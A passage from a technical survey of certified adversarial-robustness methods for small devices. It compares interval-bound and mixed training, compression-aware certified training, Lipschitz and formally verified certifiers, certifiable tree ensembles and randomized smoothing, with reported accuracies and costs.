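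*VeriCompress* (Kaur, Xiao and Salekin, 2022) reports that keeping ε fixed at its full value from the first training step produces a trivial model. Intervals widen from layer to layer. If each of seven layers doubled the width, an input range of ±8/255 would become about ±4. The loss then depends almost entirely on the widths, and the quickest way to reduce them is to shrink every weight until all classes get the same score.

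Developers therefore start at ε = 0 and raise it slowly, while they shift the weight from the ordinary loss to the interval-bound loss:

κ·L + (1 − κ)·L_IBP

In the original recipe, κ falls from 1 to 0 as ε rises to its final value. For CIFAR-10, Kaur and colleagues train for 330 epochs, or passes through the training data. They begin to raise ε at epoch 15 and reach 2/255 after another 150 epochs.

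Later work dropped κ as unnecessary. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, restored it and used an automatic search to set its values, along with the learning rate and other settings. At 2/255, the clean accuracy of plain interval training rose from 66.84% to 71.40%, and its certified accuracy rose from 52.85% to 55.54%. The resulting settings often had larger values of κ and longer schedules than earlier work had used.

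### Mixing in adversarial examples

The interval-bound loss overestimates the worst possible loss. In the example network, the interval-bound loss is 0.91 and the worst possible loss is 0.64, so training gives up accuracy to guard against outputs that the network can't produce. An attack can underestimate the worst possible loss, because the loss at an adversarial example can't exceed it. Newer methods aim for a loss between the interval bound and the attack's value.

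MTL-IBP takes a weighted average, α·L_IBP + (1 − α)·L_adv, where L_adv is the ordinary loss at an adversarial example. SABR finds an adversarial example and computes interval bounds only for a small box around it. The next table gives these losses for the example network, with α = 0.5 for MTL-IBP and a box of radius 0.1 around (1.0, 0.7) for SABR.

| Loss | Margin or bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
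| Ordinary | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Adversarial, if the attack finds the worst point | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| SABR | −0.1 | 0.74 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.1 and −0.4 | 0.78 |
| Interval-bound | −0.4 | 0.91 |

With SABR or MTL-IBP, the training loss may fall below the true worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier computes them after training, without using the training loss.

However, the gain in accuracy requires a stronger verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained several published configurations for perturbations of 2/255 and checked them using CROWN without branch and bound. The interval-trained network had 67.35% clean and 53.21% certified accuracy. The SABR network had 79.66% clean accuracy, but CROWN certified only 46.29%, whereas SABR's developers had reported 62.84% certified accuracy with complete verification. Checking the best SABR networks from the automatic search took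 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut that to 227 hours and left the set of best networks unchanged. A developer who wants a device to check its own intervals should therefore consider plain interval training, even though its published accuracy is lower.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a teacher to the mixture by training the certified network to imitate the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network of the same design. Averaged over six runs at 2/255, this raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%.

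### The best results on CIFAR-10

The benchmark *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained networks with many of these methods under equal conditions and found that the claimed advantage of recent methods shrinks considerably when the older ones are properly tuned. The table includes figures that Kaulen and colleagues quote from the benchmark's 2025 version.

| ε | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
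| 2/255 | MTL-IBP, *CTBENCH* | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| 2/255 | SABR, Kaulen and colleagues | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist, De Palma | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP, *CTBENCH* | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| 8/255 | Plain interval training, Kaulen and colleagues | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist, De Palma | 55.18% | 35.05% |

The VNN-COMP 2026 networks from the previous section do slightly better at both limits. At the larger limit, 8/255, progress has almost stopped. Plain interval training, introduced in 2018, certifies as many images as any later method when tuned well, although the newer methods keep a few more points of clean accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at 8/255, since networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound do better.

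All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because many developers tune their settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they repeated the search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, every method did worse at 2/255, though some of that drop may come from training on fewer images.

The usual test network is also far too large for a microcontroller, with seven layers and about 17.2 million weights.

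### VeriCompress

VeriCompress trains a small certified network from scratch. The user supplies a large untrained network, called the backbone, and the number of weights that the device can hold. The tool then works as follows:

1. It sets whole filters or units of the backbone to zero until the remaining weights fit the budget.
2. It trains with a certified loss that combines interval bounds with CROWN. The updates also reach the zeroed parts, so some of them come back into use.
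3. At regular intervals it ranks the filters or units in each layer by the ℓ2 norm of their weights and zeroes the smallest until the network fits the budget again.
4. At the end it deletes everything that is still zero, which leaves an ordinary dense network of the required size.

Kaur and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN), handwritten digits (MNIST) and a pedestrian data set of people and objects that look like them. They used only interval bounds for certification. The limit ε was 0.4 for MNIST and 2/255 for the other data sets.

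| Backbone and data | Full size | Clean / certified | Compressed size | Clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer, CIFAR-10 | 0.215 million | 54.3% / 42.9% | 0.085 million | 50.6% / 41.0% |
| 7-layer, CIFAR-10 | 17.2 million | 66.3% / 47.0% | 1.6 million | 55.1% / 43.8% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.2 million | 57.2% / 46.0% | 0.4 million | 51.0% / 41.5% |
| 7-layer, SVHN | 17.2 million | 73.8% / 55.4% | 2.2 million | 66.9% / 47.7% |
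| 7-layer, MNIST | 1.97 million | 97.7% / 87.8% | 0.74 million | 95.1% / 80.1% |
| 7-layer, pedestrians | 321.5 million | 71.6% / 36.5% | 90.5 million | 68.7% / 24.2% |

The smallest CIFAR-10 network would take 85 kilobytes at one byte per weight, and its certified accuracy is only 1.9 points below its backbone's. The pedestrian network, which is closest to a real product, loses a third of its certified accuracy and is still too large for any microcontroller.

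Kaur and colleagues compare VeriCompress with Hydra and FaShapley, two methods that first train a large robust network and then prune it. With about 10% of the seven-layer network left, Hydra's clean accuracy fell to 10.0%, the chance level for ten classes, and FaShapley's to 19.5%, compared with 55.1% for VeriCompress. The baseline figures come from the FaShapley paper because Kaur and colleagues could not reproduce them with the published code. On one workstation graphics card, VeriCompress trained the seven-layer network in about 2.1 hours, FaShapley in 5.2 and Hydra in 5.8.

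The uncompressed four-layer backbone has half as many weights as the compressed ResNet, yet it has higher clean and certified accuracy. The compressed seven-layer network has over seven times as many weights as the four-layer one and gains less than one point on either measure. For CIFAR-10 at this limit, a developer should therefore first try certified training on a network that already fits.

The paper's "resource-constrained" device is a Google Pixel 6 phone with 8 GB of memory. On this phone, compression cut the time per image from 6.4 to 3.5 milliseconds for the seven-layer network and from 4.54 to 0.81 milliseconds for the ResNet. These are speed-ups of 1.8 and 5.6 times, a wider range than the two to four times in the abstract. The speed-ups could be quite different on a microcontroller.

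### Compression Aware Certified Training

Xu and Singh's method, CACTUS, trains a single network that the developer can compress to several sizes after training. It runs each batch of images through the full network and through a copy with a randomly chosen share of its weights (25%, 50% or 75%) removed. It then computes a mixture of ordinary loss and SABR loss for each, averages the two results, and updates the shared weights.

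They trained the seven-layer network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and certified it with α,β-CROWN. The CIFAR-10 results show the effect of removing 70% of the network after training, either as individual weights or as whole filters and units. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Training | Pruning | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | None | 79.21% / 62.83% | 52.38% / 35.13% |
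| SABR | 70%, single weights | 73.31% / 57.27% | 49.96% / 31.73% |
| SABR | 70%, whole filters | 71.62% / 54.92% | 46.20% / 22.38% |
| CACTUS | None | 78.29% / 61.90% | 51.97% / 34.76% |
| CACTUS | 70%, single weights | 79.30% / 64.74% | 51.94% / 32.46% |
| CACTUS | 70%, whole filters | 76.37% / 61.63% | 50.76% / 30.41% |

The rows for whole filters matter most on a small device, because removing a filter leaves a smaller dense network, while removing scattered weights saves time only if the software can skip the zeros. CACTUS has its clearest advantage in these rows, with 30.41% certified against 22.38% for SABR at the larger limit. For single weights the advantage is 0.73 points, less than the standard deviation of either method over three runs.

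Someone should reproduce these results before a product depends on them, because some of the numbers are doubtful. Another table in the paper gives SABR's certified accuracy after 70% pruning as 28.89% instead of 31.73%. In one MNIST row, certified accuracy is higher than clean accuracy, which is impossible by definition. The 64.74% in the table would mean that a network with 70% of its weights removed matches the best full-sized ones.

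Extreme pruning works badly even with CACTUS. Removing 99% of the weights leaves about 172,000, which would fit on a microcontroller, but the pruned network reaches only 28.34% clean and 18.45% certified accuracy at 2/255. The four-layer network of Kaur and colleagues is about the same size and reaches 54.3% clean and 42.9% certified accuracy with a weaker verifier.

SABR took 296 minutes to train at 8/255 on a data-centre graphics processor, and CACTUS took 416 minutes, 41% longer. Training on five pruned copies per batch instead of one took 1,124 minutes and raised certified accuracy at 70% pruning by only 0.05 points.

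CACTUS also has a variant for quantization, which trains against the worst small change to the weights. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a quantization step, so training against changes that large covers the rounded weights, though not the rounding of intermediate values. At 8/255, conversion to 8-bit integers cut this variant's certified accuracy from 32.65% to 28.81%, and SABR's from 35.13% to 1.12%. The SABR figure may overstate the effect of rounding. In the same experiments, conversion to 16-bit floating point lowered SABR's clean accuracy by 12 points at 2/255, although that format normally changes a weight by less than 0.05%, so a fault in the conversion seems a more likely cause than rounding.

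### Why a pruned network needs new certificates

Pruning can reduce certified accuracy even after certified training. At 8/255, pruning whole filters to remove 70% of the SABR network reduced clean accuracy by 6 points and certified accuracy by nearly 13, so measuring only clean accuracy would understate the loss in certified accuracy by about half.

A certificate applies to one function, and pruning changes that function, so the certificate may no longer hold. Pruning h1 from the example network changes the margin to 0.7 − h2. At x = (1.0, 0.5) the margin is 0.2, so the decision is unchanged and a normal test doesn't reveal a problem. But at (1.3, 0.8), which is within the limit of 0.3, the margin is −0.4, so the old certificate is false. Pruning h2 instead leaves a margin of h1 + 0.7, which never drops below 0.7, so the network becomes more robust.

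An old certificate applies to the pruned network only if someone proves that pruning lowers the margin by less than the old lower bound at every input within ε. In the example, the bound was at most 0.1, but pruning h1 can lower the margin by as much as 1.1. It is usually simpler to prune first, do any further training, and then verify the final network.

### Who pays for certified training

Training these networks takes extra computation on the server. A training step that computes both the ordinary loss and the interval bounds needs roughly three forward passes instead of the usual one, and methods that use adversarial examples need several more for the attack. Tuning multiplies this computation. Kaulen and colleagues trained 300 networks for each method and limit. With SABR, which takes 296 minutes per network, training that many would take one graphics processor about two months.

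Certified training changes the values of the weights but not their number, so each decision takes the same time, memory and energy as before. However, the network makes more errors. At 2/255, De Palma's certified network classified 81.55% of clean images correctly, compared with 88.23% for its adversarially trained teacher, which is 67 more errors per thousand images. At 8/255, the figures were 55.13% and 78.16%, or 230 more errors per thousand.

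Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If an altered input counts as correct only when the network has a certificate for it, De Palma's figures imply that the certified network gives more correct answers than its teacher once an attacker alters about 10% of inputs at 2/255, or 39% at 8/255. If one instead trusts AutoAttack as a measure of robustness, the teacher gives more correct answers however many inputs are altered, because it is also more accurate under attack (73.26% against 70.71% at 2/255, and 41.62% against 36.80% at 8/255). The case for certified training therefore depends on concern about an attack stronger than AutoAttack. It also depends on which decisions the attacker targets, since these averages weight all errors equally, and wrongly opening a door may matter more than misreading hundreds of photographs.

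## Certificates cheap enough to compute on the device

A device can certify each live input with a single run of the network if its developer knows how fast the margin can change. Suppose the margin over a competing class changes by at most L, its Lipschitz constant, for each unit of ℓ2 change in the input. An input with margin m then keeps its class under any change smaller than m/L, its certified radius. L depends on the weights and not on the input, so a workstation can compute it once before the product ships.

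The device runs the network as usual, subtracts each competing score from the highest one, and checks that each difference is greater than L·ε. A ten-class model has 45 pairs of classes, so it needs 45 stored constants, or 180 bytes at four bytes each. If ε is fixed, the developer can store the products L·ε instead, so the device doesn't have to multiply. A forward pass takes hundreds of thousands of multiplications even in a small network, so the check adds almost nothing to the time or energy of a decision.

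### Computing the constant

The norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a change in its input. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the product of all the layers' norms is a valid L.

In the example network, the first layer turns an input change (a, b) into (a − b, a + b). The result is always √2 times as long as (a, b), so the layer's norm is √2. The margin, h1 − h2 + 0.7, changes fastest when h1 and h2 move by equal amounts in opposite directions, at √2 per unit. The constants −1 and 0.7 cancel when one compares two inputs. So L = √2 × √2 = 2, and at x = (1.0, 0.5) the margin of 0.7 gives a certified radius of 0.7/2 = 0.35. This is the exact distance to the decision boundary, because raising x2 from 0.5 to 0.85 brings the margin to zero.

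The bound is exact because no step overestimates the change. The first layer is a scaled rotation, so it stretches every change by the same factor, √2. Raising x2 lowers h1 and raises h2 by the same amount, and the margin is most sensitive to changes in that direction. Both units stay active all the way to the boundary, so ReLU doesn't shrink the change.

At other inputs, the same L gives a radius smaller than the true distance to the boundary. At (0.2, 0.9), the unit h1 is off and the margin is 0.6, which gives a radius of 0.3. The true distance is 0.42, because with h1 off the margin can change by only √2 per unit of distance.

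The product of the layer norms is a much looser bound for most networks, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Take a network with h1 = ReLU(3·x1), h2 = ReLU(0.1·x2) and margin 0.1·h1 + 3·h2. Each layer has a norm of about 3, so the product is 9. But each input is multiplied by 3 in one layer and by 0.1 in the other, so the true Lipschitz constant is only 0.42. The certified radius is therefore 21 times too small, and the error can multiply with each further layer. Delattre and Cao (2025) note in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* that the product grows exponentially with depth and that computing the exact constant is NP-hard.

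They also give a formula for when L bounds the whole list of scores instead of one margin. The difference between two scores can change √2 times as fast as the list, so the radius becomes m/(√2·L). Anyone using a published L needs to know which kind it is, because omitting the √2 when L bounds the whole list overstates the radius by 41%.

Lipschitz certificates, which use ℓ2, lose much less on a few sensor readings than on photographs, because the gap between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits grows with the number of inputs. The gap is a factor of about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and only 1.7 for a monitor with three sensors.

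### Training for a small constant

Shrinking the weights doesn't by itself increase the radius. Halving the last layer's weights and biases, for example, halves both L and the margin, so the radius stays the same. Training has to increase the ratio of the margin to L.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced a way to do this in 2021, called globally robust training. It adds one class to the network, meaning "not certified", whose score is the highest value of

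(score of a competing class) + L·ε

If the example network gives its chosen class 0.7 and the other class 0, the extra class scores 0.6 at ε = 0.3, so the decision is certified. At ε = 0.4 the extra class scores 0.8, the highest of the three, so the network abstains. No training image has "not certified" as its correct label, so the ordinary loss pushes every image's margin above L·ε. Training also lowers the layer norms, which makes their product a much better estimate than for an ordinary network. Tobler and colleagues trained their digit network this way with ε = 0.45 and certified it at 0.3. They then discarded the extra class, leaving a normal network for the device.

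Another approach builds every layer so that its norm can't exceed 1. Such a layer is called 1-Lipschitz. If the example's two layers are each divided by √2 and the constants rescaled to match, L becomes 1 and the margin becomes 0.35, so the device can read the certified radius directly from the scores. Delattre and Cao describe three designs:

- Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its norm. It caps the largest stretch at 1 but lets other directions shrink. If a typical change shrinks by 30% per layer, only 3% of it is left after ten layers, and the margins shrink with it.
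- Orthogonal layers preserve every length. One way to get them is the Cayley transform, W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and A is any matrix whose transpose is −A. Training adjusts A.
- Convex potential layers compute x − (2/‖W‖²)·W·σ(Wᵀx + b), where σ is an activation such as ReLU. This is 1-Lipschitz for any W.

Orthogonal layers suit a small device well because the matrix inversion happens during training. The device stores the finished W and multiplies by it as usual. A convex potential layer uses W twice, so it needs about twice as many multiplications for the same storage. Neither design helps with standard transformers, because their self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

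Making certificates this easy to compute lowers accuracy. Delattre and Cao say that Lipschitz networks need more data and more parameters than ordinary ones, which is a particular problem when flash storage is short. They put the largest certified radii at about 0.5 for these networks and about 3 for randomized smoothing. The 78.1% certified accuracy mentioned earlier for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 limit of 0.141 comes from a globally robust network with nearly 88% clean accuracy. Tobler and colleagues cited that result as the state of the art in 2025. It isn't directly comparable to the 64% that certified training reaches at 2/255, because that limit uses the ℓ∞ norm and allows ℓ2 changes of up to 0.43, three times as large.

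The most recent gains come from adding randomness. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines spectrally normalised convolutions with random filters and random noise in the attention step, and keeps the whole network's Lipschitz constant at 2 or below. It reports certified accuracy up to about 7.3% higher than earlier leading defences, with the largest gain on chest X-rays. To run such a network, a device would need a source of random numbers and possibly several passes per decision, which reduces the advantage of Lipschitz certificates on small hardware.

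### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

The arithmetic is simple, but programmers still get it wrong. Besides the bug described earlier, Tobler and colleagues found that the original code for globally robust training certified any input whose class scores were all equal, at any ε. Such an input lies on the decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. They used gradient descent to find inputs like this for all three of their networks. A check written for a microcontroller should reject ties, which are more likely there because an 8-bit score has only 256 possible values.

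Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The programmer states what each function must guarantee, and Dafny rejects the program unless it can prove the guarantee from the code. They proved two main things:

- The code that computes the constants never returns a value of L that is too small.
- If the check returns "certified" for a list of scores, then every input that produces those scores keeps its class under any ℓ2 change up to ε.

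The proofs take a few standard facts of linear algebra as given, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Power iteration, the usual way to compute a layer's norm, could not satisfy the first guarantee. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by MᵀM, where M is the weight matrix, and measures how far M stretches the result. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small. An unlucky starting vector can make the error much larger. For the layer above with weights 3 and 0.1, starting from (0, 1) gives 0.1 at every step, although the norm is 3.

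Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces M with MᵀM n times, then takes the 2ⁿ-th root of the result's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). For the first layer of the example network, whose true norm is 1.4142, this gives 2 with no repetitions, 1.68 with one, 1.54 with two and 1.4145 with eleven. The certified radius at (1.0, 0.5) rises from 0.247 to 0.3499. Stopping early gives a smaller radius, but the certificate is still valid. The program also rounds the matrix entries to keep them short, and adds a bound on the rounding error to the result.

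The table gives the results on a 2021 MacBook Pro. Sizes assume one byte per weight.

| Data | Size | ε (ℓ2) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time to compute L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.2 MB | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.4 MB | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.8 MB | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

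On the same networks, the unverified code certifies at most 0.22 percentage points more inputs than the verified code, and some of those extra certificates could be unsound. The clothing network is about as accurate as ordinary networks of the same type, so robust training sacrifices little accuracy on that task. The CIFAR-10 network would fill or exceed the flash storage of most microcontrollers.

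Each decision takes 8 milliseconds, regardless of the network's size. Tobler and colleagues compare this with published median times of 10 milliseconds to 7.3 seconds for other methods on similar networks.

The certifier accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums. The published program therefore can't handle the example network, which has two biases. Biases don't affect L, though, and Tobler and colleagues expect the extension to be straightforward. The proof also assumes that the network computes with real numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports false certificates from this certifier when the network ran in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and the problem got worse at lower precision.

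### Decision-tree ensembles

Many sensor tasks don't need a neural network. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf that gives the class. These comparisons need no multiplication, so a tree runs well on a cheap chip. Developers usually combine many trees into an ensemble that decides by majority vote. A tree's output jumps at each threshold, so the tree has no Lipschitz constant and needs a certification method that doesn't rely on one.

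A single decision tree is easy to certify, in time proportional to its number of nodes. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, such as "temperature above 0.48 and vibration at most 0.6". The certifier visits every leaf and calculates the smallest change that would move the input into that leaf's box. The decision is robust if no leaf with a different class lies within ε.

Ensembles are harder to certify because attacks on different trees can conflict. Suppose a machine monitor reads a temperature of 0.50, ε is 0.04, and three trees all vote "normal". Tree A votes "normal" only above 0.48, tree B votes "normal" only up to 0.52, and tree C ignores the temperature and can't be flipped. An attacker can flip A by lowering the reading or B by raising it, but can't do both. At least two trees always vote "normal", so the ensemble is robust even though two of its three trees are not. In a large ensemble,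 the certifier has to work out which of many such attacks are compatible, which is NP-complete even when every tree has only one split.

In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the ensemble to be "large-spread", meaning that any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart. At ε = 0.04 the thresholds must be more than 0.08 apart, so 0.48 and 0.52 break the rule. An attacker can move a reading only within an interval of length 2ε, which can't contain thresholds from two trees. Changing a feature can therefore affect at most one tree, so attacks on different trees never conflict.

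The certifier can then treat each tree separately. It finds the smallest change that flips each tree, sorts these changes by size, and combines just enough of the smallest to flip a majority. Suppose the two smallest changes in a three-tree ensemble are 0.03 and 0.04. The combined change is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 in ℓ2, so the ensemble is robust at ε = 0.04, but it is 0.04 in ℓ∞, so an attack at that ε succeeds. The answer is exact, and the running time grows as N + m·log m for N nodes and m trees.

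Ordinary training almost never produces such an ensemble. In Calzavara and colleagues' experiments, any two trees from a normal random forest broke the rule, because the trees reuse the same important thresholds. Their training tool therefore starts with up to six times as many trees as it needs and repeatedly adds the one with the fewest conflicts to the ensemble. It pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts and drops the tree if conflicts remain after a set number of rounds. For larger ensembles, it divides the features into groups and trains a separate set of trees on each.

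The experiments used ensembles of 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6 on two-class problems. The table shows results for the largest ℓ∞ limit on each data set, and each entry gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. Some entries contain ranges because SILVA, a verifier for ordinary ensembles, timed out on some inputs.

| Data | ε (ℓ∞) | Ordinary forest | Large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 96% / 50–52% | 92% / 89% |
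| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.015 | 99% / 62–72% | 99% / 94% |
| Malware (REWEMA) | 0.015 | 98% / 78% | 88% / 88% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94% / 81% | 85% / 82% |

The restriction works very well on the images. Moving the thresholds apart makes it harder to attack several trees at once, so the ensembles become more robust as well as easier to certify. It works less well for malware and spam, where clean accuracy drops by 9 or 10 points. At the smaller limit of 0.005, the ordinary malware forest has 98% clean and 88% certified accuracy, while the large-spread one has 89% for both. SILVA could also verify the ordinary forest completely, so that forest is the better choice for a developer who only needs offline certificates.

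The speedup is largest where ordinary verification is slow or fails to finish. On the digits, with limits of 60 seconds and 64 GB per image, SILVA took 14,448 seconds for the whole test set and left 190 images unresolved. Raising the limits to ten minutes and 100 GB still left 168 unresolved. Calzavara and colleagues' verifier, CARVE, resolved every image in a total of 129 seconds, using 0.03 GB. Training the large-spread ensembles took longer than usual, up to 1,835 seconds for web spam.

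Those times come from a server, but the method should also fit on a microcontroller. An ensemble of 101 full trees of depth 6 has 6,363 splits, which take about 25 kilobytes at four bytes each. A prediction checks 606 of them, and certification checks each split at most once, so a certificate needs roughly ten times the work of a prediction. Certification needs little working memory beyond one number per tree. If the thresholds use the same integer units as the sensor, an ℓ∞ check involves no rounding.

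The number of features is a more serious limit for IoT devices. The data sets above have between 254 and 784 features. For a monitor with three readings, each scaled from 0 to 1, at most 13 trees can have thresholds on the same reading at ε = 0.04. If every tree uses all three readings, the ensemble can't have more than 13 trees.

### Boosted trees

Popular libraries such as LightGBM and XGBoost build boosted ensembles, in which each tree returns a number and the sign of the sum decides the class. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the large-spread condition to these ensembles.

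With boosting, certification for an ℓ∞ limit is even simpler than with voting. The certifier finds the worst leaf that the attacker can reach in each tree, adds up the losses, and checks whether the total changes sign, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes. For ℓ2 and most other norms, however, the problem is NP-hard again, even for large-spread ensembles. With voting, every flipped tree changes one vote, so the attacker should start with the trees that need the smallest perturbations. With boosting, some trees need larger perturbations but change the total by more, and choosing the best set within the limit is the knapsack problem. Calzavara and colleagues solve it with a table of all possible perturbation totals, which is fast when the perturbation sizes are moderate whole numbers. Otherwise, the certifier can round the sizes down and the limit up, which makes it incomplete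 but keeps it sound.

Boosting removes most of the loss in accuracy. For ℓ∞ attacks, the large-spread ensembles matched the accuracy of ordinary LightGBM ensembles on all three data sets, with 97% on clothing and 99% on both digits and web spam. On web spam at ε = 0.0008, 96% of test inputs were classified correctly and certified. The new verifier took 4 seconds for 500 of these inputs, while SILVA took 2,142 seconds on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. The speedup depends on the data, since on digits SILVA was as fast at the larger limits and faster at the smallest. For attacks in other norms, the large-spread ensembles lost up to 3 points of clean accuracy.

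A developer with an ordinary boosted ensemble can use the same ℓ∞ check without retraining. The check adds up the worst reachable leaf of every tree. This sum may overestimate the damage, since a single perturbation may not be able to reach all of those leaves at once, but it never underestimates it. The certificates are therefore sound for any boosted ensemble, and the large-spread condition is needed only for completeness. The developer can first run the check on the test set and, if it certifies enough inputs, ship the existing model with on-device certificates.

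## Randomized smoothing and its cost on small hardware

Randomized smoothing can certify a network of any design without examining its weights. The device makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them, and returns the class with the most votes. The original network is the base classifier f, and the voting model is the smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + n) = c) is highest

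The Gaussian noise n changes each input value by its own random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cullen and colleagues point out that only the steps before the input layer and after the output layer change, so a developer can keep the existing network code.

### From votes to a radius

Let p_A be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy of x to the leading class A. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p_A is above one half, g returns A for every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

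R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a standard Gaussian falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. If σ is 0.25 and A gets 90% of the votes, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The proof compares the cloud of noisy copies around x with the cloud around an attacked input. An attack of length r moves the centre of the cloud by r/σ standard deviations in one direction and doesn't change its shape. The certifier knows only that f answers A on a region that contains a share p_A of the original cloud, so it has to assume the worst region with that share. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, identifies that region. It has a flat edge at right angles to the attack, at a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attack brings the cloud's centre closer to the edge by r, so A still gets at least this share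 of the votes:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

The top class keeps more than half the votes, and therefore wins, as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

No larger radius can be proved from p_A alone, because for any attack beyond this radius, there is a base classifier with the same p_A whose smoothed version changes its answer. An earlier method, PixelDP, derived a smaller radius from differential privacy. Smoothing is also connected to the Lipschitz certificates of the previous section, because Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the input moves, whatever the network's weights are. The developer sets this constant by choosing σ and doesn't have to compute it.

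A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same votes, but the added noise also hides more of the image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues got their best result at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, which gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy. At a limit of 3, the best σ was 1.0, and clean accuracy fell to 44% and certified accuracy to 12%. They trained the base classifiers on noisy images because an ordinary network often fails on them.

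### Sampling, the Clopper–Pearson bound and abstention

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it from votes. The radius formula still holds if p_A is a lower bound on the true probability. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as A.
2. Run f on n new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for A.
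3. Compute a lower confidence bound p_A from the count, with an error rate α that is usually 0.001.
4. If p_A is above one half, return A and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new copies because a class that won the first vote by luck would otherwise carry that luck into the estimate.

The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. For k votes out of n, this is the value of p at which the chance of getting k or more votes is exactly α. If all n votes agree, that chance is pⁿ, so the bound is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001, 100 unanimous votes give p_A = 0.001^(1/100) = 0.933 and a radius of 1.50σ, which is the largest radius 100 samples can certify.

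The error rate applies to each certificate separately, so an attacker who can submit the same input thousands of times may eventually obtain a false one. Lowering the error rate requires little extra sampling. At 100,000 samples, going from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

The noise must also be independent of the input for the confidence bound to hold. If a device reuses one stored set of noise samples or generates them predictably, an attacker who knows the samples can search for an input on which they give a misleading vote.

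A device that needs only a decision can use far fewer samples. It returns the leading class if the lead is statistically significant and abstains otherwise. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

Those figures are for unattacked images. An attacker who can't change the winning class may still narrow its lead enough to make the device abstain. In the example network with σ = 0.25, the original class gets 93% of the votes at (1.0, 0.5) but only 63% at (1.0, 0.8), which is within the certified radius. A device with 100 samples and an error rate of 0.001 needs at least 67 votes, so it would abstain about three times in four. With 1,000 samples, it needs 553 votes and gets about 630. If abstaining stops a machine or locks a door, the developer should choose the number of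 samples with such an attack in mind.

### The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which is easy to confuse with the base classifier because they use the same weights and usually agree on clean inputs. In the example network at (1.0, 0.5), the exact share of votes is 93.2%, which gives a radius of 0.37. The base classifier changes its decision at a distance of 0.35, when x2 reaches 0.85. At (1.0, 0.86), the smoothed classifier therefore still returns the original class, while the base classifier returns the other one.

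A device that runs the base classifier once per input has no smoothing certificate, even if a workstation has computed valid certificates for 10,000 test images. Those certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier. A buyer can check by asking how many noisy copies of each input the device classifies. If the answer is one, the certified accuracy in the documentation does not apply to the device.

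A reasonable compromise between one pass and 100,000 per input is for the developer to certify the test set on a workstation with 100,000 samples per input, while the device classifies each input with 100 or 1,000. The offline certified accuracy then describes the model that the device approximates, apart from abstentions and the small error rate. The device still does not certify live inputs.

### How long the samples take

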